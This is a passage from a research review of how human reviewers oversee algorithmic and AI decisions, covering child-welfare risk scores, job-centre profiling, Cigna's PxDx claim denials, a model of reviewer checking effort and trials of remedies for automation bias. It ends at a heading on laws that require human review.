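Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each. Some teams had access to a risk score, which they were supposed to open only after their initial discussion.

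The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team reconsidered a child's unexplained cuts because of a score of 16. Staff mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one worker called them "useless". When a high or low score conflicted with their view, staff looked for reasons to discount it. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the old concerns behind the score.

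Many of these objections were sensible, since the tool had no information about the new allegation. But Eiermann and colleagues saw nobody question a score that agreed with the team. The study did not track what happened to the children, so it cannot show whether the teams were right.

A score can improve a discussion without moving the decision closer to the score. In Grimon and Mills's trial, children seem to have benefited even though decisions varied little with the scores. The lack of a clear relation between scores and decisions in Douglas County therefore doesn't show that the tool was useless there. The order of events may explain part of the difference between the two studies, though neither tested this. The trial's teams saw the score before they deliberated, so they could use it to guide their questions.

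Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, staff could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. When teams could see the score, they screened in somewhat fewer low-risk reports but did not screen in more high-risk ones. The effect faded over time.

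Haim and Vaithianathan also report that following the score would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. This comparison favours the algorithm partly because the tool was built to predict removal, while staff have to apply a legal standard to the new allegation. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool used in the Colorado trial.

The study's design is also weak. Morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, so the teams may have differed in more than their access to the score. The paper describes a before-and-after comparison of morning and afternoon meetings, but later reports that unreliable timestamps made it impossible. The results are best read as a sign that the tool had little influence.

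### The outcome of the decision not taken

In all of these studies, researchers can see what happened after the agency's decision, but not what would have happened after a different one. Economists call a version of this difficulty the selective labels problem, because the agency's decisions determine which cases have the outcome data researchers need.

Suppose staff screen out 100 families with high scores, and 10 of the children later go to hospital with injuries. Visits might have prevented only four of those injuries, and might have helped some of the other 90 children in ways that hospitals don't record, so it doesn't follow that 90 overrides were good and 10 were bad. If staff had instead investigated all 100 families and no child was hurt, nobody could tell whether the visits had prevented harm or the children would have been safe without them.

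The evidence from the software fault is incomplete because Fogliato and colleagues could check whether a family needed services only if staff had screened it in. They have no comparable check on the families that staff turned away. Grimon and Mills largely avoided this problem in their main comparison by randomising access to the score and using hospital records for everyone, but they faced it again when they tried to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone.

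Researchers can compare whom staff and an algorithm would choose even without data on outcomes. Cheng and colleagues calculated that if Allegheny County had followed the algorithm alone, the share of children screened in would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap does not show that the staff's choices protected children better. The tool was more accurate than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was designed to predict, but the staff were trying to achieve something else.

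### Swedish caseworkers who did worse than the algorithm

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, estimated some of the unseen outcomes at the Swedish Public Employment Service. An algorithm there predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work. It recommends a support programme, such as coaching or training, for people with poor prospects, and independent job search for the rest. A caseworker meets the jobseeker remotely and makes the final decision.

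If a jobseeker joins a programme, nobody learns whether she would have found work without it. But jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so they are matched more or less at random. Each caseworker therefore sees a similar mix of people, though some caseworkers assign programmes much more readily than others. Rambjer used these differences to estimate how many people would have found work on their own if the service had always followed the algorithm.

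The test is whether the people left to search alone find jobs, because if they do, the programmes have probably gone to those who needed them more. The employment rate in this group was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Caseworkers also lowered overall employment when they departed from its advice.

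Poor forecasting does not fully explain this. When caseworkers overrode the algorithm because they thought people had good prospects, those people found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were partly pursuing other aims. For example, they gave more programme places to native Swedes, whom the algorithm had recommended less often than their prospects warranted. Employment then fell among natives and did not change among immigrants.

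Caseworkers could in principle have improved on the algorithm, because the person with the worst prospects is not always the one a programme helps most. Someone with middling prospects might need only a little coaching to get a job. Grimon and Mills suspect that child-protection teams made this kind of judgement, picking out the children who would gain from a visit. But the Swedish caseworkers' choices were, on average, no better than the algorithm's at reaching people in need or at raising employment.

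### What the successful cases have in common

Staff in Allegheny County and in the Colorado trial had information the model lacked, some time to consider it, and the authority to act on it. A reviewer who approves insurance denials in batches may have none of these. But the researchers mostly inferred that these conditions mattered, because the only thing anyone randomised was access to the score.

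Independent information has the strongest support as a condition for useful review. Staff in Allegheny County could hardly have made up for missing records without another way to see them, and the Colorado county deliberately kept its tool narrow so that staff would have information the tool lacked. However, no study compared staff with and without such information. The Swedish caseworkers also learned things in their meetings that were not available to the algorithm, so extra information is not enough. It may need to bear on the decision as directly as a new allegation of abuse does.

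There is less evidence that giving reviewers more time helps. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that having time to inspect the records helped. In the Colorado trial, the score helped more in discussions of at least 15 minutes, but hard cases take longer to discuss, so this does not show that extra time improves decisions. The Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and still rarely reconsidered.

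Reviewers had real authority to override the automated system in all of these agencies, including those where that authority did little good or some harm. Allegheny County's approval rule restricted it slightly. The possible automation bias appeared in exactly the cases where that rule applied. That is a reason to test whether such rules discourage justified overrides, though 41 cases are too few to show whether they do.

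Two other explanations are possible. Grimon and Mills think deciding in groups may have helped, but they found no clear evidence that larger teams protected children better. The teams in Douglas County also worked in groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's workers had learned to read case records before the tool existed. They do not know whether workers hired later, who have always worked with scores, would catch the same errors.

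## When does sign-off become rubber-stamping, and how can it be measured?

An approval looks the same on file whether or not anyone examined the case, so rubber-stamping is hard to detect from outside. One long-running dispute concerns doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, who reportedly took about a second to approve each denial.

### What Cigna's software compared

An American doctor's bill to an insurer has one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx process (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who has to approve the denial. According to The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, PxDx covers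 about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. One is the vitamin D test, for which more than 200 diagnoses qualify.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents and interviews with former employees that Cigna's medical directors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..." Over two months in 2022, the medical directors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

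Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the time available per case can be roughly estimated without it. An internal spreadsheet listed 121,000 PxDx cases for one medical director in January and February 2022, and former Cigna doctors said these were denials. If she had worked on nothing else for 40 hours a week, she would have had about ten seconds for each.

The process made economic sense only if each review cost very little. Conventional denials, with screening by a nurse and then review by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars each to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, which its officials estimated would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, and a conventional review would have cost more than that.

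One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency. The patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The case shows that a wrong denial could get through review, but one case selected by reporters is not enough to estimate how many did.

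### Cigna's reply

Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as simple software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payment. The review happens after treatment, so it does not prevent care, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied claim. The Cigna Group adds that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in the process, that those denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny.

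These figures are compatible with the reported 300,000 denials. If those denials were 6% of the total, the software would have handled about 5 million claims in those two months. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, told the broadcaster OPB that PxDx does approve matching claims automatically and that the story was about the rest. The 94% is the software's approval rate and doesn't measure the decisions of the doctors, who see only the claims that fail to match.

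In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It also said that before approving a denial, the medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

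According to Cigna, the doctors saw the procedure, the diagnosis and the policy, which the software had already compared. That matters much more for the quality of the sign-off than whether a code-matching rule counts as an algorithm.

### The litigation

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and some of their allegations go beyond ProPublica's reporting. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors denied claims in batches of "hundreds or thousands", whereas ProPublica's source said 50. According to Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna also gives 50 as the maximum and says each claim is reviewed individually. The plaintiffs also allege that Cigna knows only about 0.2% of policyholders will appeal. They cite an analysis of insurance-marketplace plans for this figure, but an internal Cigna document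 that ProPublica saw put the expected share at 5%.

The latest substantive ruling is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (31 March 2025). At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

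The plaintiffs' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge rejected the reading that an algorithm can make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicts with the plain language of the plan. He added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs allege, cannot even oversee the algorithm.

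Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had testified that these three never received the letters that accompany PxDx denials, and the plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. The other three could continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to administer the plans according to their terms, and two of them with a claim under California's unfair competition law.

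In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a timetable for deciding whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected policyholders, with the first brief due in October 2026 and the last in March 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut. How long the doctors actually spent and how many denials were wrong remain undecided.

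### Polish clerks who almost never disagreed

The public evidence on Cigna is about how quickly medical directors signed off on proposed denials, and how often they rejected one is not known. For Poland's job centres, which used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, there is evidence of how often staff rejected the software's choice.

The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. The German research institute HIIG reports that the software calculated it from answers chosen from fixed lists, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. About 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. Clerks were supposed to make the final decision, but according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they overrode the software in just under 1 in 100 cases.

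Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from their supervisors. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software recorded every change to a profile and the clerk was expected to type in a justification, while accepting the profile required no explanation. Poland later withdrew the system, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on data-protection procedure (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*).

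The Polish clerks dealt directly with the people they were profiling, so they probably knew things that the fixed answers left out. Cigna's doctors had almost no information beyond the codes. Lack of information is therefore more likely to explain the quick sign-offs at Cigna than those in Poland, where time and the burden of justification seem to have mattered more.

### Why a reviewer stops checking

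One cause of rubber-stamping is that errors are rare. If 5% of a model's outputs are wrong, 19 out of 20 checks on average take time and find nothing, and more than a third of runs of 20 outputs contain no error. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how much checking is worthwhile under these conditions.

In his model, a reviewer decides in advance how many minutes to spend on an output. If the output contains an error, her chance of finding it rises with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Four quantities determine her choice:

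- *q*, the share of outputs that are wrong
- *k*, the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there
- *R*, the minutes it takes to correct an error once she has found it
- *c*, the minutes that a missed error costs later, whoever has to deal with it

The reviewer should keep checking as long as another minute is expected to save more than a minute of later trouble. This gives a break-even error rate of *q*₀ = *k* / (*c* − *R*). If the model's error rate *q* is below *q*₀, she should not check at all. If it is above *q*₀, the best checking time is *k* ln(*q* / *q*₀).

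Lijo's example assumes 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to correct it and 600 to deal with one that gets through. The break-even rate is then about 0.85%, and his formulas give these results:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best checking time per output | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
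| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

As the model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer works faster, and as many errors get through as before. Her catch rate falls even though she is behaving sensibly. At 0.5%, approving everything unread is the efficient choice, provided she knows the error rate and has accounted for the full harm a mistake could do.

A reviewer often has too little reason to check, because someone else bears most of the harm from a missed error. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 600 minutes of work, but only 60 of those minutes are hers. The error rate above which checking is worth her time then rises to 10%, so she no longer checks a model that is wrong 5% of the time. At Cigna, the cost of a wrong denial fell on the patient or the doctor who had provided the treatment. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.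 ProPublica does not report whether the scorecards affected anyone's pay, but they measured volume, as did the targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Having to justify an override makes acting on an error more work. If writing and defending a justification took our reviewer another 20 minutes, the break-even rate would rise from 10% to about 17%. If it took more than 50 minutes, she would be better off staying silent even about an error she had noticed.

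Reviewers take longer to find an error when they lack independent information. A medical director with van Terheyden's file could have read why his own doctor had ordered the test, but with only the codes, she could have studied the claim for an hour without finding out. In the model, lacking this information makes the average time to find the error so long that no amount of checking is worthwhile.

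Misplaced trust has a similar effect. If the true error rate is 5% but the reviewer believes it is 0.5%, she stops checking. In Lijo's example, this saves about 9 minutes per output but loses about 25 minutes on average to additional errors. The belief can also persist because a reviewer who rarely checks finds few errors. Lijo calculates that excessive trust leads to larger losses than an equal degree of excessive suspicion, so it is safer to overestimate a model's error rate.

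Lijo tested part of the model in an experiment with AI reviewers instead of people. An AI model checked AI-written briefs containing figures from company filings. When given an error rate ten times lower than the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. It also tended to check either everything or nothing, instead of adjusting gradually as the formula predicts.

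How closely human reviewers follow the model is uncertain, though Lijo cites an earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people did weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. The exact checking times depend on his assumption about how quickly people find errors. His more general result, that a reviewer with too much trust checks no more and misses no fewer errors, also holds under other assumptions about search.

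### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Organisations can usually obtain an override rate easily because their software records it, but the rate alone is a poor measure of review quality. Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50. The first examines the cases and catches 40 errors, while the second picks 50 cases at random and catches 2.5 on average.

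| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 2.5 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 10 | 47.5 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 10 | 47.5 |
| Correct outputs approved | 940 | 902.5 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 5% |

A target for overrides would therefore be easy to meet without looking at a single case.

The override rate is more useful when the error rate is known from another source, because a reviewer cannot catch more errors than the number of decisions she overrides. If the Polish clerks overrode 1% of profiles, they caught at most a fifth of the errors if 5% of profiles were wrong, but could have caught all of them if only 1% were. The low override rate and the reasons clerks gave for it make rubber-stamping likely, but they are not enough to calculate the share of errors the clerks caught.

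### What other measures can miss

Review time is also easy to record, and a very short time can rule out a careful examination, since nobody reads a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But an average can hide differences between cases, because a doctor who approves 50 claims in a minute may have spent most of it on one of them. A long review is weak evidence of care, as the reviewer may have been doing something else while the case was open on her screen. Some checks do take only seconds, such as confirming that a code is missing from a list, but then the doctor adds little to what the software has already done.

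Later reversals, such as successful appeals, reveal actual mistakes, but only those that somebody contests. If a tenth of Cigna's 300,000 denials had been wrong and 5% of those patients had appealed, appeals would have revealed at most 1,500 of the 30,000 errors. Even a contested error can go uncounted, since an appeal can fail, as Van Terheyden's first did. A reversal also does not always mean that the first reviewer was careless. Cigna says that it pays some denied claims once the doctor submits a corrected diagnosis code, which the medical director could not have seen.

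Seeded errors come closest to measuring the catch rate directly, because the organisation knows how many it planted. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought of planting, and these may be easier to catch than the model's own errors, as in the laboratory experiments. Reviewers who recognise a test may also examine it more carefully than a real case. Seeding also does not show how many correct outputs a reviewer rejects, so somebody has to examine her other overrides to find out.

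Independent re-review can measure both kinds of mistake on real cases. A second person examines a random sample of decisions, ideally without knowing what the model recommended or the first reviewer decided. In the example above, a sample of 100 outputs approved by the careful reviewer would contain one error on average, compared with five for the random reviewer. About one in three such samples from the careful reviewer would contain no errors, so a small sample can distinguish good review from none but cannot measure good review precisely. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 consecutive cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

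The second reviewer also needs better information than the first. A doctor who saw only the codes on a PxDx claim would probably agree with the denial, but that would be weak evidence that the denial was correct. Experts can differ even when they have the records, as the two doctors who considered van Terheyden's appeals did. Some of the apparent errors found in a re-review will therefore be disagreements between competent people. An organisation can estimate how many by having a third person examine part of the sample.

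## Which changes to the review process help people catch more errors?

If seeded errors or re-reviews show that reviewers miss too much, an organisation can change what reviewers see beside each output, the order in which they work, or which cases they get. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides the usual remedies into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is.

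A fair test of any change to the review process has to count both the errors reviewers catch and the correct outputs they reject, because simply making reviewers more suspicious increases both.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows reviewers how likely each output is to be wrong, so they can concentrate on the doubtful ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such a signal with 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence score and traffic light for each recommendation.

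According to the trial's registered design, three AI models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For comparison, wrong advice had lowered scores by 14 points in the same researchers' 2025 trial.

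The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it does not show how much the cues helped when the advice was wrong or whether they made physicians less likely to follow correct advice. If the cues had no effect on the three cases with correct advice, they must have raised scores on the three with wrong advice by about 15 points. Outside an experiment, though, most recommendations are correct. If only 5% were wrong, a drop of less than one point on the correct ones would cancel a 15-point gain on the wrong ones.

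The planted errors may also have made the traffic light seem more effective than it is. Other models can probably detect a flaw that a researcher wrote into a recommendation more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves. If all three models make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light next to a wrong answer.

Everyone in the treatment group saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial cannot separate their effects. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study that compared five ways of telling 272 participants about an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy, which Wang calls the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Participants made better decisions when they were shown how the system had done on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.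 This makes sense, because an overall figure doesn't help a reviewer tell which outputs are wrong.

Wang's method needs a set of past cases with known answers. A hospital can often build one from laboratory results, but a passport office would struggle to do so because it rarely learns which of its approvals were mistakes.

### Explanations

An explanation may expose a faulty step in the model's reasoning, but it may also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from scans and a short description. Some worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step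 reasoning towards a single diagnosis. Any errors in the advice were GPT-4's own mistakes, not ones planted by the researchers.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their own data on how often radiologists followed wrong advice only partly support this:

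| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five (first choice) | 65% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the researchers separated wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation from those with an incorrect one.)

Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than a list, but it did not lead radiologists to reject more errors than a bare diagnosis did. Some of its advantage arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason in steps. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That restriction excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most.

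*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI model's systematically biased predictions. In an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, the biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops is small and could easily be due to chance.

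Neither of the two experiments shows that people caught more errors with an explanation than with the prediction alone, although their results on explanations seem to conflict. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestions, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Highlighting passages without giving reasons had no significant effect.

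Explanations also take time to read. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. Explanations may be worth the extra reading time if reviewers reject too much good advice, but there is little reason to expect them to help reviewers catch more errors.

### Links to evidence

A link to the source lets the reviewer check a claim without relying on the model's account of it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, and the court's own review is then the main protection against a bad claim. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted such a judgment and found that it should have refused 4% and reduced the sum in 10%.

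Their software checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor has proved the date of the last payment. For each one, it extracts passages from the case file, confirms that they really appear there, and writes a recommendation based on the confirmed passages. The reviewer sees the recommendation and the passages, and can open the original page.

In the experiment, 66 law students took an 80-minute training session and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the software. Students who used the software judged about 94% of requirements correctly and took about 37 seconds per requirement, compared with 88% and 49 seconds for those without it. The software helped most with facts buried in the files, which averaged 55 pages. For example, accuracy on the date of the last payment rose from 78% to 88%.

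Students with the software also caught more bad claims. They rejected 17 of the 18 claims in which the creditor had asked for too much, while unaided students rejected 11. Of the 11 claims with the most serious defects, students with the software rejected 9 and unaided students rejected 8, which is too close to show a difference. Students with the software caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some on claims that unaided students had judged correctly.

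This is good evidence for the whole package but not for the links alone, because no group saw the same recommendations without quotations. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which giving people evidence they could check reduced over-reliance, while free-form explanations increased it. The website also treated any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied, which may have put the unaided students at a disadvantage because they worked more slowly.

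Links can lead a reviewer to read only the quoted passages and miss a contradiction elsewhere in the file. They also can't point her to a document that the creditor never filed.

### Recording a judgement first

If reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the model's, the model cannot influence that first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this procedure with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, if they had to enter a provisional answer before seeing its output. The extra step did not lengthen the task, but these radiologists were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

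Judging first therefore seems to reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance. That increase can be large, as with the endoscopists described earlier, who kept 64% of their wrong verdicts when the AI offered the right one. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a first hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards.

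The method is most useful where following a wrong output would do more harm than ignoring a right one. If the software stores both answers, the organisation can also see how often reviewers change their minds and, once the truth is known, whether they were right to. But where reviewers now approve outputs in seconds, forming an independent judgement on every case would take far more time than the 19 radiologists' results suggest, because those radiologists were already reading each X-ray properly.

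### Dividing cases between people and models

An organisation can also let the model decide some cases and people decide the rest, instead of asking people to combine their judgement with the model's. Agarwal and colleagues make the most detailed argument for this, based on an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients.

The radiologists worked with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and an AI system's predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, or with all three. They knew that the AI had used only the X-ray. For each condition they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether to treat or follow up. The researchers used three designs:

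| Radiologists | Patients each one read | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | 15 patients with each set of information, none repeated |
| 33 | 60 | Every patient with all four sets, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI, then with it |

The first design compares averages, while the other two show how a radiologist's estimate for a given patient changes when she sees the AI's prediction.

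Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

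#### Why the predictions did not help

The average combines gains and losses. Predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them less accurate when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the researchers' model, an ideal reader gives a full weight of 1 both to her own evidence and to whatever the AI adds. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. Underweighting the AI loses some of the benefit of its advice, but cannot by itself make a radiologist worse off, because she still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

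They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined. Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, considers the patient's history and puts the probability at 10%. The AI detects the same shadow and puts it at 40%. Since 40% is above the usual 20%, she takes the prediction as a new reason to suspect the condition. With the weights above, her estimate rises to about 16%. But she had already allowed for the shadow, so the prediction may have given her no new information.

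The researchers worked out how radiologists making this second mistake would revise each estimate, compared with an ideal reader. They then measured how seeing the prediction changed the radiologists' actual error. Error here is the distance between the estimated probability and the correct answer, which is 0 or 1.

| Expected revision | Share of readings | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
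| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost exactly cancel, which is why the average gain was close to zero.

#### Who should decide which case

When the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who had seen its prediction. When its confidence was low, radiologists did better without seeing the prediction. So there are few cases in which a radiologist should work with the AI's help.

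Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide cases between radiologists and AI for one condition, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), assuming each reading by a radiologist costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything, the most accurate division reduces the harm from wrong decisions and saves $4.90 per case in radiologists' time.

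Nobody in the experiment worked under this arrangement, so its benefits were calculated rather than observed. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only those that were difficult for the AI. The calculation also considers one condition at a time, although an X-ray can show several. The result also depends on how radiologists currently use predictions. If they combined the evidence correctly, they should see the AI's prediction in most of the cases they handle when a missed diagnosis would do serious harm. Even in the experiment, 48% of radiologists performed better on average with the prediction.

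The drawback for sign-off is that no one reviews the cases the model decides alone, so anyone who can alter an image to make the model confident will also avoid human scrutiny.

Another option is to have a formula combine a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's prediction. Based on the experiment, the researchers estimate that the best such combination would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. A person would still review every case, so this would save no reviewing time. Reviewers who know that a formula will adjust their answers might also exaggerate them to get the result they want.

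### A second reviewer

If one reviewer catches half of the wrong outputs and a second, working separately, catches half of the rest, together they catch 75%. In practice they usually catch less, because errors that are hard for one person to spot tend to be hard for another.

Murphy's *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a breast-screening study that used an AI system as an extra reader. Cancer yield was highest, at 25%, among exams flagged by both the AI and one radiologist, so a separate opinion can be very informative. However, radiologists trusted the AI's flags less than their colleagues' flags, even though the AI's were more often correct. An extra reader helps little if the people who settle disagreements discount its flags.

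That study added software to a team of radiologists, so it is only indirect evidence for adding a second person to a sign-off. The extra work created by a second person is easier to estimate. In the audit of debt cases, trained law students who checked the same files separately agreed 88% of the time on whether the last payment met the legal requirements. At that rate, an office with two independent reviewers for that question would have to settle a disagreement in about one case in eight, in addition to paying for the second reading of every case.

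### Popular remedies with little evidence

Training and warnings, probably the most common remedies, are not enough. The physicians in the 2025 trial had taken an AI course, but wrong advice still misled them. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 example cases with the AI's output and made them pass a comprehension test, but the radiologists still misused the predictions. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat. Agarwal and colleagues also randomised a financial incentive, the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference.

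Seeded errors with immediate feedback are more promising. Airports already use a version of this, inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. In laboratory experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), volunteers searching images for rare targets missed many of them. Short retraining periods, with frequent targets and full feedback, helped them stay alert when targets became rare again. But finding an object in an image differs from judging a recommendation. The nurses and physicians in the pilot study described earlier received feedback after every case, yet their trust in the AI barely changed. No trial seems to have tested whether seeded errors make people better at reviewing a model's recommendations.

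Limiting reviewers' workload gives them more time for each case, but more time doesn't guarantee a better review. The Los Angeles court's attorneys have about four minutes per debt case. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court refused none, although six had defects that should have stopped them. Unaided law students, with up to ten minutes per case, rejected 8 of 11 defective requests. But the students also had a checklist and fresh training, so the extra time may not explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues set their radiologists no time limit, and the radiologists still made mistakes. Some minimum time is necessary, however, because a reviewer with ten seconds per case cannot open a link, read an explanation or form her own judgement.

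## What do laws that require a human reviewer demand?

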